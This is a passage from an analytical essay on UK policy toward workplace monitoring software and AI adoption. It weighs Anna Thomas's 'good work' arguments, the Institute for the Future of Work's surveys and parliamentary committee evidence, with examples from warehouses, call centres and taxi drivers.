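| A statutory code of practice, with guidance | Tribunals could take the code into account and raise compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored it | A worker must first win another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
| A legal duty to consult and negotiate | Employers would have to seek agreement with unions or elected representatives, but could proceed without it | Cost and delay, especially for small firms |
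| Guidance without statutory force | Employers would get practical advice and examples | Employers could ignore it |

None of the three would create the impact assessment that Thomas wants, and the code is the kind of statutory guidance she had expected to fail. It could still cost employers money, since a packer who won £12,000 for unfair dismissal could receive up to £3,000 more. But many people who work under such targets are not legally employees and so cannot claim unfair dismissal, as ministers acknowledged.

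Only the second option matches what Labour had promised. *Make Work Pay*, the TUC's response of 28 September, quotes the party's commitment that "at a minimum" employers would have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology. Ministers nevertheless said they might do nothing if the evidence did not show a clear problem. The evidence they cited was very uncertain, with estimates of the share of employers using such tools ranging from 20% to 85%.

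The Communication Workers Union also responded to the government's consultation on workplace monitoring, with examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial work. It argued that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence, at significant cost to employers (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026). The government had still not settled on a policy in early December (Neil Hodge, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, 2026).

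### Existing rules first?

Thomas appeared before the Business and Trade Committee on the day the consultation opened. Another witness, the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane-Fox, who had recently stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, wanted the government to make better use of existing regulations before adding more. She said she imagined a small business on her shoulder, asking her not to give it more to do.

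There is a good case for relying on existing law. The data regulator's recruitment audits, for example, needed no new statute. Employers must also assess risks to health and safety, and sometimes consult workers about them, so an inspector could already ask the warehouse whether its packing target was causing injuries. But existing rules do not generally require the warehouse to consider whether the target left packers any control over their work, or to publish what it found. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC gave the committee another reason for legislation: without a legal minimum, a logistics company that treats its staff well can be undercut by one that does not.

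Lane-Fox called transparency about algorithms "low-hanging fruit", and when Justin Madders asked whether it was an absolute baseline, she said it was "entry level". Thomas agreed. She described gaps between the Employment Rights Act and the data Act, and suggested an overarching law that would require more information sharing and consultation, from the developers of a system to the workers who use it. She said the law could rest on principles, work alongside guidance for particular sectors and regulators, and be "built up and deployed over time". Transparency alone would show the packers how the software calculated their target, but it would not require the warehouse to change the target.

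## Why should good work be a policy goal, and does the evidence support it?

To assess a packing target, an employer needs some idea of what a good result would be. Thomas's standard is good work. She argues that it should be a policy goal because good jobs matter to the people who do them, and because employers get more from new technology when the jobs around it are good. People can accept the first reason without productivity figures, but evidence could show the second to be wrong.

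### Ten principles and a theory

IFOW set out ten principles of good work on a single page in *The Good Work Charter* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2018). Everyone should have access to good work, fair pay, fair conditions, equal treatment and lifelong learning. Work should promote dignity, autonomy, and physical and mental wellbeing. Workers should also have people and institutions to represent them, and should take part in deciding and improving their own conditions. IFOW hoped that employers would use the charter as a checklist and that engineers would use it to consider how their products would affect people.

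*The Good Work Charter Toolkit*, by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), connects each principle to existing laws and guidance. IFOW adds that progress on one principle is likely to help with others. This is often plausible. For example, packers who help to set their own target will probably choose one that injures fewer of them. But the principles can also conflict. Laurence Turner of the GMB union told the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee in 2022 that some workers at risk of assault saw value in surveillance because it recorded what had happened. Such surveillance protects wellbeing but reduces privacy, which the toolkit treats as part of autonomy. The Charter does not rank or weight the principles, so employers have to settle such conflicts without its help.

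The theory came later, when Thomas, Soffia and colleagues (2023) applied the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach" to automation in *Reframing Skills*. Sen devised the approach to assess how well societies are developing by looking at what people are able to do and be, with income and training counted as means to that end. Two workers might take the same course in data analysis, but if only one has childcare and lives near firms that want analysts, only that worker has gained a real opportunity. Sen uses the term "conversion factors" for circumstances like these, which let people turn a resource into something they can use.

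Thomas and her co-authors concluded that governments should consider the quality of jobs as well as their number, and people's opportunities as well as efficiency. They also concluded that governments should treat workers as able to shape a technology, whereas the usual approach is to retrain workers to fit it.

The capability approach also helps answer the objection that some people would rather have a dull job with high pay than an interesting one with less. On Sen's view, they lose nothing by choosing the dull job if they could have had the interesting one, and only workers who had no choice have a complaint. This may be why the Charter's first principle is about access to good work, and it suggests that a government could pursue good work without trying to abolish monotonous jobs.

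### Jobs that the employment figures miss

Thomas also made this argument in a Guardian article, *Human values, as well as AI, must be at the core* (25 April 2023). She wrote that the government often judged the economy by unemployment, which was close to a record low, but that the unemployment rate does not measure the quality of jobs. An area could gain professional jobs without losing its mundane, low-quality ones. Ministers were relying on technology to create better jobs, but she wrote that "new technologies do not automatically create better jobs". She thought automation could do so if employers invested in people as well as tools. For example, a school might use AI to analyse pupils' data, leaving teachers more time to teach.

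Thomas also complained that the select committee's report on the labour market, published four days earlier, had neglected good work. That was a little harsh, because according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *BEIS Committee Report*, the MPs had quoted her evidence on good work and productivity and called for impact assessments and a right to consultation.

Employment figures count redundancies but not changes in the work of people who keep their jobs. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC gave the Business and Trade Committee a good example. British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant because customers were using AI chatbots. The workers who stayed were getting the calls the chatbots could not handle, from angry customers or about problems with no easy solution. They asked whether their pay would reflect the harder work, and Cantwell-Corn said the company refused to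 discuss it.

Gilbert and Thomas, in *The Amazonian Era* (2021), argued that employers in essential services were copying the methods of gig-economy platforms, defining work by whatever an algorithm could measure and making it more intense. In their survey, 49% of workers felt less fulfilled by their work after changes made in the previous five years, 55.7% felt less valued by their employer and 38% felt less valued by society. The survey is evidence that many workers were unhappy with recent changes, but it is weaker evidence that software was the cause, because the changes were not necessarily algorithmic and the five years included the first year of the pandemic.

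Turner's union had asked members directly about surveillance, in the same survey in which only 4% were sure that their employer used algorithms. Overall, 32% said surveillance at work was harming their mental health. Among the 4% who were sure, close to half said this, but that group was only about 60 people.

At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Mark Pawsey challenged Thomas for calling lower-skilled and poorly paid occupations more "vulnerable" to automation, and asked why that was a bad thing. Thomas conceded that it might not be. She said automation could create good jobs and improve conditions, but "at the moment we are not seeing that happening".

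Pawsey had a point, because a job is exposed to automation if a machine could do much of it, but whether the worker is vulnerable depends on what happens next. He then suggested that removing repetitive tasks from a warehouse must be good for the staff. Turner replied that, according to GMB members, Amazon had automated some heavy lifting and raised productivity targets at the same time. These workers have less to lift but also less time for their other tasks, and without asking them it would be hard to say whether their jobs had improved.

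### Does good work make technology pay?

Thomas made her more ambitious claim in her answer about that warehouse. She thought "sustainable productivity" would be more likely if the company considered wellbeing, dignity, autonomy and participation as well as the number of bags a person could pack in a minute. She said good work goes with higher engagement, motivation, innovation and productivity.

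For example, suppose that a new system makes 100 packers work 5% faster, which gives the warehouse the output of five extra people. But the faster pace also makes 30 more packers leave each year, and the firm loses two months' output each time it has to find and train a replacement. Those 60 lost months equal five people's work for a year, which cancels the gain. If a replacement can start at once and learn the job in a week, the firm loses only 30 weeks' work and keeps most of the gain. Whether bad work is bad for business therefore depends partly on how easily the firm can replace people. Turner said that Amazon's focus on picking speed had contributed to its trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and that a very tight labour market was making it worse.

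Workers also know things that the software's buyers do not. Turner described engineers at a utility company whose new driving system gave them perverse instructions for their rounds. Managers threatened to discipline them for ignoring the instructions, so the engineers followed them exactly and seriously damaged a vehicle, which cost more than listening to them would have.

The main test of these ideas is the survey of employers for the Pissarides Review. *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics* (Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the survey covered 1,012 firms, though Thomas told MPs in 2026 that it covered "2,000—I think it was". Of the firms surveyed, 79.2% had introduced AI, robotic or automated equipment for a physical task in the previous three years, and 78.8% had introduced similar software for a cognitive one.

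Warwick Business School, whose professor James Hayton led the research, announced that nearly 80% of UK firms were using such technology. The survey cannot support that claim, because it left out firms with fewer than 20 employees and deliberately oversampled large ones. Firms with 20 to 249 staff made up 90% of the list from which the researchers drew their sample, but only 43% of the sample. The questions also counted automation without any AI, so a bakery with a new automatic slicer could have answered yes.

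Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, surveyed workers instead and found that 20% used software incorporating AI in 2024. Both results could be right, since a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses the technology. But the survey of workers is a better guide to how many people's jobs have changed.

Of the executives at the 864 organisations that had adopted the technology, 69.3% expected the quality of affected jobs to improve and only 4.9% expected it to fall. Their answers contrast sharply with those of the workers in *The Amazonian Era*, though the two surveys asked different questions. The executives were also judging technology that their own firms had chosen to introduce, which probably affected their answers. They gave a single answer covering pay, hours, interesting work, personal development and having a say, so a firm that raised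 pay and removed all discretion could have reported an improvement.

Hayton and colleagues' results on "high-involvement" management are the important ones for Thomas's claim. This kind of management means treating staff as an investment, training them, telling them about new technology, consulting them before adopting it and letting them use their own judgement. Firms that scored higher for this also tended to report better effects on job quality, but the correlation was only 0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Taken alone, involvement would account for less than 4% of the variation between firms. The same executive usually rated both the firm's management and its results, so some of the correlation could come from optimistic executives rating both highly.

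Executives with a better opinion of the technology reported more net job creation, but the researchers could be confident of this link only in regions with strong education and good internet connections. This fits Sen's idea of conversion factors, since the same technology seems to help people more in some places than in others.

Thomas and IFOW also worked with the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, to write eight case studies of responsible AI adoption for Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The cases included small firms and the public sector. Thomas told the Business and Trade Committee that there were "pockets of good practice", but that no employer involved its staff systematically in choosing tools, redesigning jobs, developing skills and planning career paths. The case studies can offer other firms ideas to copy, but they cannot show that Thomas's full approach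 works because none of the eight employers had tried it.

### Better pay, but less security

The Institute for the Future of Work (2026) published three more papers in February. One, produced with the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre (Digit), matched data from over 2,000 employers with data from more than 5,400 workers. It found that AI adoption was associated with higher pay, and that lower-paid and less qualified workers had the largest relative gains. The gains were strongest where firms used AI widely and workers had a real say in decisions, including those about pay.

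This is encouraging, and it goes against the common fear that new technology always widens inequality. But it is better evidence about how firms share gains than about how they make them. Workers who help set pay may win a larger share of the technology's earnings even if their involvement didn't make it more productive.

Another of the papers, published in 2026, complicates Thomas's argument. It used a survey of 4,853 employees to compare older digital tools with newer technologies such as AI, wearable devices and robots. The older tools were often associated with better jobs, especially where the employer's policies put staff first. The newer ones could be associated with lower job security and wellbeing, and good policies did not reliably make up for this. A year earlier, according to Personnel Today, the Pissarides Review's final report had found that employers could mitigate the effects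 of new technology on wellbeing by putting people first. The 2026 paper suggests that this is harder with the newer technologies, which matter most to the argument.

IFOW deserves credit for publishing a result that weakens its case. But when it introduced the three papers, it called institutions, such as staff policies and worker representation, "the decisive factor" in who benefits from innovation. IFOW's *February Newsletter* (2026), which Thomas signed with the team, calls institutions "key drivers", which is closer to what the research supports.

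### What causes what?

In July 2023, at the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Kennedy asked Thomas whether research suggested that more regulation and stronger rights for workers would reduce productivity. "The short answer is no," Thomas replied, but she acknowledged the main weakness in the evidence, that there was "nothing on causation". The research found only that firms which informed and involved their workers tended to have better outcomes.

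A well-run firm may consult its staff and also choose better software, train people properly and notice mistakes sooner, so its results would be good even if the consultation contributed nothing. A company with 20 similar warehouses could test whether consultation helps by introducing the same system in all of them, involving the packers in ten chosen at random, and comparing output, injuries and resignations a year later. None of IFOW's surveys has this design.

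Some support comes from outside IFOW. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, told MPs in July 2026 that the firms which did best during the computer revolution tended to be relatively decentralised, with decisions made at lower levels. Firms with fewer layers of management are now adopting AI faster too. Frey argues that nobody yet knows the best uses of a new technology, and that the people who work with it are best placed to find them by experiment. He also warned against treating adoption as success, because if everyone uses AI to write emails, "the result of that is just going to be more emails".

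Frey's evidence comes from firms that differ in many ways, and letting workers decide how to use a tool is different from asking their opinion before buying it. But he gives a convincing reason why involvement might raise productivity, one that applies best to new and flexible tools. Involvement would do little for the packing target, which leaves workers nothing to experiment with. Carly Kind, then of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had raised a more basic doubt in 2022, when she told MPs that research was inconclusive on whether AI raised productivity at all.

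Even a proven effect would have limits. Cantwell-Corn pointed out that companies introducing driverless cars do not need to listen to drivers, because they intend to replace them. He also said that Ford rehired 300 experienced engineers after an AI quality-control system failed, and that it planned to let them go again once they had trained the machines. Such an employer has a commercial reason to involve workers only while it needs their knowledge.

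Nor does a company need to offer good jobs to succeed. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, yet the Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages* found that its American delivery drivers earned an average of $19 an hour, against $35 for unionised drivers at UPS.

The research also doesn't fully support Thomas's answer to Baroness Kennedy, because the firms in these studies chose to involve their workers. A law would mostly change the behaviour of firms that had chosen not to, and some of them might consult badly or only for show. The studies give no reason to expect that regulation would damage productivity, but they don't show that it would help. The case for compelling these firms to involve workers therefore has to depend mainly on the harm bad work does to people.

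### Moving between jobs

Thomas and IFOW have had more success persuading the government to study the subject. *The Amazonian Era* called for a cross-government strategy on work in 2021, and in the Guardian article Thomas complained that no council, strategy or minister was coordinating policy. IFOW's Pissarides Review then recommended a dedicated unit. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which IFOW welcomed. The unit monitors AI's effects on the economy and the labour market and advises on when new policies are needed. Abigail Gilbert of IFOW sits on its expert panel.

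The government's aims for the unit include "a fair, dignified future of work" and better jobs, which is close to Thomas's language. Frey told MPs that Britain lacks the data to follow AI's effects in real time, so the unit has useful work to do. But if it counts only vacancies and redundancies, it will miss changes like the one at British Gas. Cantwell-Corn supported the unit but warned against waiting for forecasts, because people are bad at predicting technology, and some measures, such as investment in skills, would be worthwhile anyway.

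At the July 2026 hearing, Thomas said that the total number of jobs had not changed much, and that policy should concentrate on "work transitions", the moves people make as tasks, skills and roles shift within jobs, firms and sectors. Frey gave a reason to worry about these transitions. Computers turned some bank tellers' jobs into more skilled ones, but the tellers did not necessarily get those jobs, because a firm can hire people who already have the skills it wants.

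For its remaining paper from February, IFOW surveyed over 4,000 employees about what holds them back. The most common barrier was difficulty finding interesting jobs nearby, which 26.5% reported, and 20% did not have enough time to search and apply. Barriers most affected lower-paid workers and those who had been in the same job for a long time. Employees faced fewer barriers where employers offered training or where the workplace had unions or other representatives.

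Thomas gave taxi drivers as an example of people without a buffer. Asked whether the government was ready for driverless cars, she said it was not. Drivers have low pay and few skills that transfer to other work, and no organisation has the resources to help them change jobs. She contrasted them with finance administrators, whose jobs are also very exposed to AI but who have clearer routes into other roles. This answers Pawsey better than Thomas's 2022 answer did, because it explains why two equally exposed groups may not be equally vulnerable.

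Cantwell-Corn told the committee that London has 100,000 private hire drivers. He said the first large effect in American cities with driverless taxis had been on pay, with drivers' takings down by around 10% in places such as Seattle and Phoenix. A London driver who lost a tenth of her income would still count as employed, so the unemployment figures would not change. The new depots and control rooms will need staff, but nobody knows whether those jobs will be secure or well paid, or whether former drivers will get them.

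Thomas's argument about productivity also helps drivers the least. Many are self-employed, so they have no personnel department to consult or retrain them, and the companies replacing them would gain little by doing so. Help would have to come from the government. Thomas asked for a "robust policy response" and support for people changing jobs, but she did not tell the committee what that support should include or who should pay for it.
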